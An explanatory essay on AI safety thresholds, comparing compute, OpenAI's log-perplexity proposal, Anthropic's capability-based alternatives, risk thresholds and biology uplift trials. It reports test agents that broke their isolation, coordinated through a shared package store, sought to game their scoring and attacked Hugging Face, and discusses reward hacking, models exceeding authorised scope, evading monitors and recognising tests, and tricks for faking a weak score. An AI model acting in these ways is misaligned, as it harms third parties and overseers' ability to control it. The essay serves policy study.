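Training compute is a poor guide to which of the leading models is more capable. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Yet GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training, where a given amount of compute then produced larger improvements. A compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but exempted GPT-5.

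A fixed compute figure also corresponds to a different level of performance each year, because developers keep finding ways to train models more efficiently. In 2024 Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued for three years, a developer could match a $10^{25}$ FLOP model with about $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, far below the EU's figure. Companies' budgets have also grown, so the presumption now covers many models that are no longer close to the most advanced. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP by mid-2025.

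The American figure has the opposite problem. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP each, and many far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that had advanced the state of the art. If McCandlish's figures count every stage of training, as California's threshold does, then most of these models are not frontier models under California law. Anthropic would still have to publish a safety framework if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but it would not have to publish the report that the law requires with each new frontier model for the models below it.

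### How log-perplexity works

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare models by log-perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Unlike compute, log-perplexity reflects better algorithms and data as well as bigger training runs.

The measure applies to pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then turn into a product through post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for doing them well.

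To measure log-perplexity, a tester gives the base model a text that was not in its training data. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the text has $n$ tokens, then

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. With natural logarithms, the log-perplexity $L$ is 1.15. The perplexity is $e^L$, or 3.16, about what it would be if the model had split its probability equally among three tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

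Converting log-perplexity to perplexity depends on the base of the logarithm. The notes *Perplexity of a probability distribution* use powers of 2, while *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) uses powers of $e$. OpenAI treats log-perplexity as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, which machine-learning software normally calculates with natural logarithms, so its base is more likely $e$. If so, GPT-3.5's log-perplexity of about 0.99 is a perplexity of 2.69, and GPT-4's 0.91 is 2.48. With base 2, the perplexities would be 1.99 and 1.88. GPT-4's is lower with either base.

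### The abilities along OpenAI's curve

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models from GPT-3.5 onwards, a figure that developers normally keep secret. It measured the models on a fixed sample of its internal code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki matches some of the values with abilities that OpenAI noticed at about the same point.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity (natural logarithm) | What OpenAI reports |
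|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further new abilities expected, but not known |

The differences in prediction error look small. As the error fell from 0.99 to 0.76, the geometric mean of the probabilities that models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki's explanation is that pretraining creates abilities that stay hidden until someone draws them out with prompts, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for over a year before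 a model with an error of about 0.76 began to solve them one after another.

Some independent research supports the idea that abilities depend on prediction error (loss). *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of data. Models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well on other tasks. On some of those tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain value, and then began to improve. However, all the models used the same body of text, the same way of splitting it into tokens and the same basic design, all of which vary between companies.

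OpenAI's own curve is weaker evidence, because the company was changing its post-training at the same time. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 might solve open problems because of better pretraining, better reinforcement learning or both. Pachocki also matched the abilities to the log-perplexity values afterwards, and says it was not clear beforehand that they would appear at those values. No one could therefore have used the curve in 2023 to choose a log-perplexity at which a model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks becomes dangerous.

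The curve is nearly flat for OpenAI's main models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then falls steeply during 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this shape may be an artefact of the measurement. Developers have been training recent models on more code, which would lower their error on a sample of code even if they were no better at anything else. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks an artefact is unlikely but notes that OpenAI admits its sample was small. OpenAI attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI doing research.

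### A limit without a number

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to train past each limit until they have reached a stated safety milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out before it answers for harmful plans. An industry standard would set the first limit and describe the milestone for passing it, and later limits would follow in the same way.

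Because lower values are better, a model crosses such a limit when

$$L(m) \leq \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the agreed value. Pachocki proposed no value for the first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign in OpenAI's post that any other developer had agreed to the plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes that developers will take it up under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which leading companies agreed to establish safety standards.

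Pachocki prefers this measure to ordinary tests for two main reasons. First, benchmarks stop being informative as models improve. GPT-4 had largely saturated the benchmarks used in GPT-2's day, and it would make little sense to test GPT-2 on most of today's, but all of these models predict tokens. Second, he expects AI to start making fundamental discoveries about pretraining "as soon as 2027", possibly many in a short time, and doubts that research on monitoring could keep up. A limit on log-perplexity would apply whether people or AI systems had made the discoveries.

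A limit on prediction error would also avoid some of the work of elicitation, since an honest developer can calculate a base model's log-perplexity in one pass over a text. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for limits. One of her colleagues, who posts under the name Tenobrus, was unsure that it was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone. Their reason was that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

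### Comparing scores between companies

A common limit is fair only if 0.76 means the same thing at every company. It currently doesn't, partly because each company has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose Alder and Birch predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, and the logarithms of their errors add up to 240 for each. Alder's tokenizer splits the passage into 300 tokens and Birch's into 250.

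| | Error per token | Error per character |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Birch | 0.96 | 0.24 |

Alder would cross a limit of 0.85 per token, but Birch would not. Measuring the error per character removes the difference. The same problem may affect OpenAI's curve, since the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer tokens per passage and a higher error per token. If OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse compared with GPT-4 than they were.

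The choice of text is harder to standardise. Anthropic published its own loss curve in December 2026, but used its own data and units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that this curve and OpenAI's can therefore be compared only in shape. OpenAI would have to give rivals part of its internal code before they could measure themselves on its scale. If the companies agreed on a public text instead, it could leak into training data, and a model that had memorised it would seem to predict very well.

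Pachocki acknowledges the difficulty and believes developers can find transferable measures if they commit to openness. Mowshowitz replies that even without such measures, the numbers are useful for comparing one company's models with each other. These comparisons are enough to track that company's progress, but not to set a shared limit. An outside body could make comparison between companies easier by keeping a secret collection of recent text and code and measuring the prediction error per character of every company's base models on it.

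### Confidence and accuracy

A lower log-perplexity also doesn't guarantee that a model is right more often. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* shows mathematically that a more confident model needs a matching gain in accuracy to get the better score. In the following invented example, two models choose between two possible tokens at each step.

| | How often the model's choice is right | Confidence in its choice | Log-perplexity |
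|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90% | 99.9% | 0.69 |
| Birch | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |

Alder is right more often but has the worse score, because it gives the correct token a probability of only 0.1% whenever it is wrong. Only Birch would cross a limit of 0.6. Large models trained on the same kind of data probably differ less than this in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. But a regulator who had only the log-perplexities could not tell whether one model scored better than another because it was right more often or because its confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

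### Progress after pretraining

Log-perplexity leaves out what post-training adds. Pachocki lists this among its weaknesses, since written reasoning makes a model much more capable without improving its log-perplexity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this his main objection in a reply on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he argues that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

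Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the same models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Like a compute threshold, this limit would have caught GPT-4.5 unnecessarily, because OpenAI had put its effort into pretraining a large model and comparatively little into post-training. The same effect appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

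A supporter of the limit could answer that post-training only draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining, so the gains must eventually run out. That may be true, but nobody knows how much is left to draw out of a given base model. OpenAI was still getting gains from post-training after nearly three years in which its main base models had barely improved by this measure.

### A test on 19 open-weight models

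How much would a limit slow progress if companies could continue to improve everything else? Vladimir Ivanov estimated this from open-weight models, which anyone can download and measure. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He measured the log-perplexity of each one's base model on text and code that had appeared after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a straight-line formula to their scores on the public index:

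$$\text{ECI} = a - bL + ct$$

Here $t$ is the release date in years, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants estimated from the data. The constant $c$ is the yearly rise in scores for models whose log-perplexity stays the same. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models had improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of their progress (with an interval of 35% to 75%) would have continued without any improvement in log-perplexity.

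If the result carries over to the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of AI progress. A 20-point gain on the index would take 2.9 years instead of 1.5. As Ivanov says, this is a maximum, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would move money and researchers into post-training. Scores at a fixed log-perplexity would then rise faster than they have so far. He adds that halving the rate would still be better than nothing and might even be the right amount.

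The formula fits well, with an $R^2$ of 0.90, but the sample has only 19 models, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. The sample includes only reasoning models, so it leaves out the largest known gain of this kind, the shift to reasoning that took OpenAI from GPT-4o to o3 in under a year. Another shift like it would make the limit much less effective. On the other hand, some open-weight developers train on the answers of stronger closed models, which frontier companies cannot do to the same extent. Post-training at frontier companies may therefore advance more slowly than the 6.9 points indicate.

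Ivanov measured log-perplexity separately on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and got much the same result with each. Focusing on code therefore does not seem to distort the measure badly in open-weight models. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI's curve has the right shape, because OpenAI used different models and a small sample of its own code.

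### The unknown floor

Even a perfect model could not predict every token, because text is partly arbitrary. A programmer can name a variable "total" or "sum", and nothing earlier in the file determines which. Log-perplexity therefore has two parts:

$$L(m) = H + K(m)$$

where $H$ is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove, and $K(m)$ is the model's avoidable error. Testers can measure the total but don't know $H$.

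If a model's prediction error falls from 0.80 to 0.76 and the lowest possible error is 0.60, its avoidable error has fallen from 0.20 to 0.16, or by a fifth. If the lowest possible error is 0.70, its avoidable error has fallen from 0.10 to 0.06, or by two fifths. Pachocki, quoted in Mint's *Explained*, expects progress to look slower near the limit while each small gain brings a larger jump in intelligence.

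This makes it hard to space a series of limits. If developers set them at 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, models might gain much more capability between the last two limits than between the first two, or they might be unable to reach the last one. OpenAI expects its models to enter the range from 0.68 to 0.70, so its researchers presumably believe that the lowest possible error on their own code is below that. The lowest possible error would be different for a different text.

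### Making a strong model look weak

Under a limit on log-perplexity, a company that wanted to keep training would benefit from a bad score, whereas companies usually want high scores on tests. Kaplan thinks this would be easy to arrange, since a developer could change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so one Z in the test text makes its log-perplexity infinite, even though the model could be extremely capable.

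A less obvious trick would be to halve the probability of every real token and give the other half to a meaningless one. This adds the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, to the model's log-perplexity. A model at 0.76 would then score 1.45 and appear far worse than GPT-3.5. Anyone using the model could undo the change by ignoring the meaningless token.

An auditor who had access to the model could undo it too, and could briefly train the model on similar text before measuring it, in case the developer had left that kind of text out. The auditor would then report the lowest log-perplexity found under any of these conditions:

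$$L^*(m) = \min_{e \in E} L(m,e)$$

This search for the best result also makes capability tests difficult. It may be easier here because the auditor is looking for the lowest error on a known text rather than for unknown abilities. But the auditor needs access to the base model, which companies guard closely, and the search removes much of the simplicity that made the measure attractive.

### What Anthropic would measure instead

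Anthropic agrees with OpenAI that some kind of limit is needed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines possible legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI developing its own successors without people), and pacing the frontier. The two companies disagree about what to measure. Mowshowitz complained on 30 November that Anthropic had said it preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative to perplexity.

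Kaplan named several measures four days later. He would keep tracking pretraining loss, but he would also track models' capability after all their training, on benchmarks such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would test directly whether models can evade monitoring. He also suggested that companies wait for a period before using a new model internally to develop its successor.

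Kaplan's case rests partly on safety. If developers could not improve their pretraining, they would rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models pursue unintended goals. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A model rewarded for passing a badly designed check can learn to cheat it. Kaplan also notes that Anthropic's larger models scored better on an automated measure of misbehaviour, where scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He warns that the larger models may also be better at recognising a test, which would improve their scores without improving their behaviour.

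Pachocki's worry about monitoring, however, is a reason to limit pretraining. A stronger base model can do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it, and Kaplan accepts this. He adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier Anthropic models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when told to. So a limit on pretraining might keep models easier to monitor but give developers more reason to use the kind of training that has produced bad behaviour. Neither company has published an experiment comparing the two risks.

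Capability tests also bring back the problems with harnesses, saturated benchmarks and deliberate underperformance, and most come too late to stop a training run. A developer can check its model's loss during pretraining and halt at the agreed value, but it learns what the finished model can do only after post-training, when it has already spent the money and has a strong incentive to use the model. The two kinds of limit could be used together. In Kaplan's figures, a loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 during pretraining, and a limit of 145 on Anthropic's index would have stopped o3 before release.

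## The gap between crossing a threshold and causing harm

Even if a regulator set limits on both loss and capability and could measure both perfectly, crossing those limits would not itself cause harm. Someone would still have to want to cause harm, get access to the model, carry out the steps the model can't do for them, and get past the people trying to stop them.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes this gap as a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome, such as the release of a deadly pathogen, becomes feasible for a particular actor. The rungs are the actor's expertise, money, materials, staff and access. Most actors already have some of these, and a model may add others by writing code, making plans or working out why something failed. The height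 of the gate represents how hard the outcome is to reach, not how bad it would be.

On this account, a model's skill is dangerous only if it reduces a real obstacle on a plausible route to harm. Someone who learns from a model how uranium is enriched still needs centrifuges, and propaganda written by a model still has to reach an audience.

### What an attacker still needs

If an attack has $k$ stages and a failure at any of them ends it, the chance of success is

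$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

where each $p$ is the chance of getting through one stage after completing the earlier ones. A capability test usually covers only one or two stages. In the following invented example, a model helps two people who want to make a biological weapon.

| | Planning | Materials | Laboratory work | Avoiding detection | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice alone | 10% | 20% | 2% | 50% | 0.02% |
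| Novice with the model | 80% | 20% | 3% | 50% | 0.24% |
| Laboratory insider alone | 60% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 13.5% |
| Laboratory insider with the model | 90% | 90% | 60% | 50% | 24.3% |

The model makes the novice 12 times as likely to succeed and the insider only 1.8 times as likely, but the insider's chance rises by 10.8 percentage points and the novice's by 0.22. Koessler and colleagues argue that marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existed before, should be stated in absolute terms. They point out that if deaths from heart attacks and from shark attacks both rose by 5%, the extra heart attacks would kill far more people. By that standard, helping one insider adds about as much risk as helping 50 novices. If more than about 50 novices make an attempt for every insider who does, the help to novices adds more risk overall, but a regulator can't learn the ratio of novice to insider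 attempts from a biology test.

The gap between crossing a threshold and causing harm varies by domain. Cyber-attacks take place entirely on computers, so a capable agent can carry out most of the steps by itself. Biological attacks still require materials and a laboratory. In a study from August 2026 that CSIS describes, researchers used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 working viruses. The work took experts, specially tuned models and extensive laboratory screening, so a similar model would help a well-equipped laboratory much more than a beginner. Nuclear weapons are harder still, because they require enriched uranium or plutonium and specialised facilities.

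Safeguards can make it harder to use a model's capabilities to cause harm. Developers can restrict who uses a model, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. The US government published a framework for such screening in 2023, but an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later. Defenders can also use AI models. After an attack in July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

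CSIS wants evaluators to specify the harmful outcome, the actor and the bottleneck the model removes. They should then report how much faster, larger, more reliable or harder to detect the attack becomes, which obstacles remain, and whether the same ability helps defenders. No single number can convey all of this, but a high score could prompt evaluators to investigate it.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

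*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public trial of how much AI models help novices with this kind of laboratory work, found little effect. The trial gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

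Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received no protocol or help from staff and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

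With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about three times in ten.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the main results, they pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or even reduced the chance of success, but the analysis gives an 86% probability that it helped.

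Leading models had already outperformed experts on written biology tests. In another study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus as non-experts with only the internet. Carrying out a protocol is evidently much harder than writing one. Hong and colleagues also found that the models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

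An expert might have noticed those errors and asked better questions. The best score a skilled evaluator can get from a model is therefore a poor guide to what a novice will get from it, even when the score is accurate.

The 2025 trial is good evidence that written tests overstated the practical help a novice could get from models at the time, but weak evidence that the help is still small. Since the summer of 2025, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen from 150 to at least 167, and OpenAI now treats GPT-6 Astra as able to give novices meaningful help. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, although they still can't do the physical lab work. There seems to be no comparable trial of 2026 models.

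### Many agents acting together

Tests can also understate danger, for example when an evaluator tests one copy of a model and the harm comes from hundreds of copies working together. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires them to attack software through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

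Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring program. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But they believed a model would read their transcripts and disqualify answers they had not obtained properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never set up the transcript check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

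The agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the others information. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active.

Sharing makes a much bigger difference than repetition. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each agent has a 10% chance of solving any one of them. An isolated agent has to solve all five itself. Agents that share their solutions need only one success among them at each step, so with $n$ agents, $k$ steps and a chance $q$ per step, the group succeeds with probability

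$$\left(1-(1-q)^n\right)^k$$

| Number of agents | Chance that any succeeds, if isolated | Chance that the group succeeds, if sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.05% | 97% |
| 700 | 0.7% | Nearly 100% |

This assumes that agents succeed or fail independently, but copies of one model often don't. Even so, an evaluator who ran 700 isolated agents and saw none succeed could be badly wrong about what 50 cooperating agents would do.

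OpenAI had not yet placed any model at its Critical cyber level at the time of the attack. The agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model. The attack did far less damage than the catastrophes that the Critical level is meant to prevent, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI set the threshold wrongly. It does suggest that the permitted test conditions, the set $E$, should include teams of agents that can communicate. OpenAI's later trials of Astra, which allowed up to 64 helper agents, partly addressed this.

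The investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

The attack began during a safety test, and no malicious person was involved. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't swarm and escape their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent this. This complicates any capability threshold, because a developer has to test a model to find out whether it has crossed the threshold, and the test itself could cause the harm.

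### What a model can do and what it tends to do

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report that cited the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions after rating it Critical in cyber, so high capability alone had not stopped a release.

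Two models with identical cyber scores, and therefore the same $C(m)$, can differ in how often they exceed their authority. If one does so in one run out of every thousand and the other in one out of every hundred thousand, a million runs would produce about 1,000 incidents for the first model and 10 for the second. This difference matters a great deal to a company that gives the model access to its own systems, but it matters little if the threat is a criminal who would tell the model to attack anyway.

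A regulator could set a separate limit on how often a model exceeds its authority. This limit would apply to the model's rate under ordinary conditions instead of its best result, and that rate would be hard to measure if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. The model's capability would still matter because it determines how much damage each incident can do.

### Limits on probability and severity

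Some industries avoid these problems by limiting harm directly. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation treats the risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In many industries, companies must reduce any risk between two such limits until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

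A risk threshold can use the same unit for every danger, such as expected deaths per year. Capability thresholds have no common unit, so a developer could unintentionally accept far more risk in cybersecurity than in biology.

A regulator can also use a risk threshold to work out a capability threshold. In the formula $H = N \times P \times h$ from Anterola and colleagues, expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm from each success. If $H_{\max}$ is the most extra harm that society will accept, a model may raise the chance of success by at most

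$$\Delta P = \frac{H_{\max}}{N \times h}$$

Suppose the limit on harm from a model is ten extra deaths a year, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. With 20 attempts a year, the model can add at most 0.05 percentage points to each attempt's chance of success. But nobody knows the number of attempts. The maximum would be 0.5 points with 2 attempts a year and 0.005 points with 200.

Even the loosest of these limits is too small to test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5%, a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues would need about 25,000 people in each group. Evaluators would have to estimate the effect with models and expert judgement instead, and companies have a reason to make those estimates low. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts to estimate different stages of an attack, which would make the overall result harder to steer.

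People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Across industries and countries, limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Limits are also hard to apply to AI, because the extra risk from a model depends on what else is available. If a company counts the models it expects its rivals to release, its own model may seem to add almost no risk, and every company could justify recklessness this way.

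Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeds one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or carry out more tests.

### Bayesian networks for cyber risk

Better risk estimates would make such limits more useful. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticise developers' cyber thresholds for treating a model as dangerous on one side of a line and safe on the other, without giving probabilities. They propose using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show how one uncertain quantity affects the probabilities of another. Each quantity has a few possible states, and new evidence about one quantity updates the probabilities in the rest of the network.

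One example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or other access. In one study, 54% of recipients clicked on links in automatically targeted, AI-written emails. The rate was about the same for emails by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing emails. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms.

A very small network can combine these figures. Suppose 60% of firms have a filter as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the others have none, and an attacker sends one AI-written email to an employee at a random firm. The chance of a click is

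$$0.6 \times 0.0275 \times 0.54 + 0.4 \times 0.54 \approx 0.22$$

If every firm had the filter, the chance would fall from 22% to 1.5%, even though the model that wrote the email would be just as persuasive. A regulator could also use the network to infer causes from outcomes. If the employee clicked, there is a 96% chance that the firm had no filter, so the regulator would know where to spend money on defence.

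Analysts already use such networks to study serious accidents that are too rare for ordinary statistics, such as ship collisions and failures that spread through industrial plants. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a standard way to turn an AI test result into a probability, and their own phishing network is only an illustration. There is no record of intolerable AI harms to check the estimates against. Some inputs may also be biased, since security firms can benefit from exaggerating threats. Someone also has to keep revising the network as attackers change their methods.

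The 60% in the example is invented, and changing it to 100% affects the result more than replacing the AI-written email with an ordinary one. The final output is also a single number, the probability of an intolerable outcome, so a regulator would still have to choose a cut-off. The main advantage over a benchmark score is that the assumptions are written down, so people can see which ones they disagree about.

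### Rules that require several properties at once

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a rule with three conditions. His essay Keep The Future Human argues that developers must not build systems that combine high levels of intelligence, generality and autonomy until they can guarantee that the systems are secure. If $I$, $G$ and $A$ are a system's levels of these properties, the rule applies when

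$$I \geq \tau_I \quad\text{and}\quad G \geq \tau_G \quad\text{and}\quad A \geq \tau_A$$

The symbols are only a way to write the rule down, since "high" has no agreed value for any of the three. Aguirre wants to leave room for what he calls Tool AI, systems that people can control and use for their own purposes. The rule would not cover a system that is very capable in one field, or one that is very general but unable to act alone.

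In the developers' safety frameworks, a high level in any one domain is enough to cross a threshold. A threshold that instead requires several capabilities together suits the danger of losing control of an AI system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could plan, handle many kinds of task and act without supervision, and a system that lacked any of these abilities would have been much less likely to carry out the attack.

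The rule is less suited to preventing misuse, because a person can supply whatever the system lacks. The models that generated working virus genomes were narrow, and researchers did the rest of the work. A skilled attacker can likewise follow a model's advice and carry out each step by hand. An outsider could also turn an exempt model into a prohibited one by adding software that lets it act repeatedly without supervision, because autonomy depends partly on such software.

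Requiring several properties also makes it easier to miss a dangerous system. If an evaluator has an 80% chance of recognising each property when it is present, and the errors are independent, the chance of recognising all three is only 51%. A rule that applied when any one of them was high would catch the same system 99% of the time, but it would also cover many harmless systems, including chess programs. Besides the rule requiring all three properties, Aguirre proposes legal limits on computing power and strict legal responsibility for the developers of systems that meet it.

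### Why ability remains the usual trigger

Developers rely on capability thresholds partly because they can test their own models but don't know how many people are planning attacks or how well each target is defended. Governments know more about attackers but less about the models. Koessler and colleagues give this split in knowledge as one reason risk is so hard to estimate.

A developer can run most capability tests before release, but other evidence arrives later. The trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks in a laboratory, and its results came out six months after it ended, by which time newer models had overtaken the ones it tested. Data on real attacks arrive even later, after the harm that a threshold is supposed to prevent.

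Capability thresholds also tend to be cautious. A model that can't improve anyone's chances at any stage of an attack adds no risk from misuse, however many attackers there are. But a highly capable model may also add little risk if attackers can't get it or lack the materials they need. A rule that requires safeguards whenever capability is high will therefore cover some models that would never have caused harm. Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies seemed to ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm rather than how likely that harm was, which can make thresholds stricter than necessary.

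The argument depends on the tests detecting the ability that matters. A test of single agents would have missed what the agents in the Hugging Face incident could do together. In such cases, a dangerous system can stay below a capability threshold, and a risk estimate based on the same tests would also be wrong.

Caution also has a downside for defenders, who can use AI to find and fix software flaws. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. CSIS warns against restricting such systems too heavily and wants defenders to have them before attackers do. A developer whose model crosses a cyber threshold could release it first to the people who maintain important software. If the threshold turned out to be too strict, the public would have waited a few months for the model, but maintainers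 could have used that time to fix flaws.
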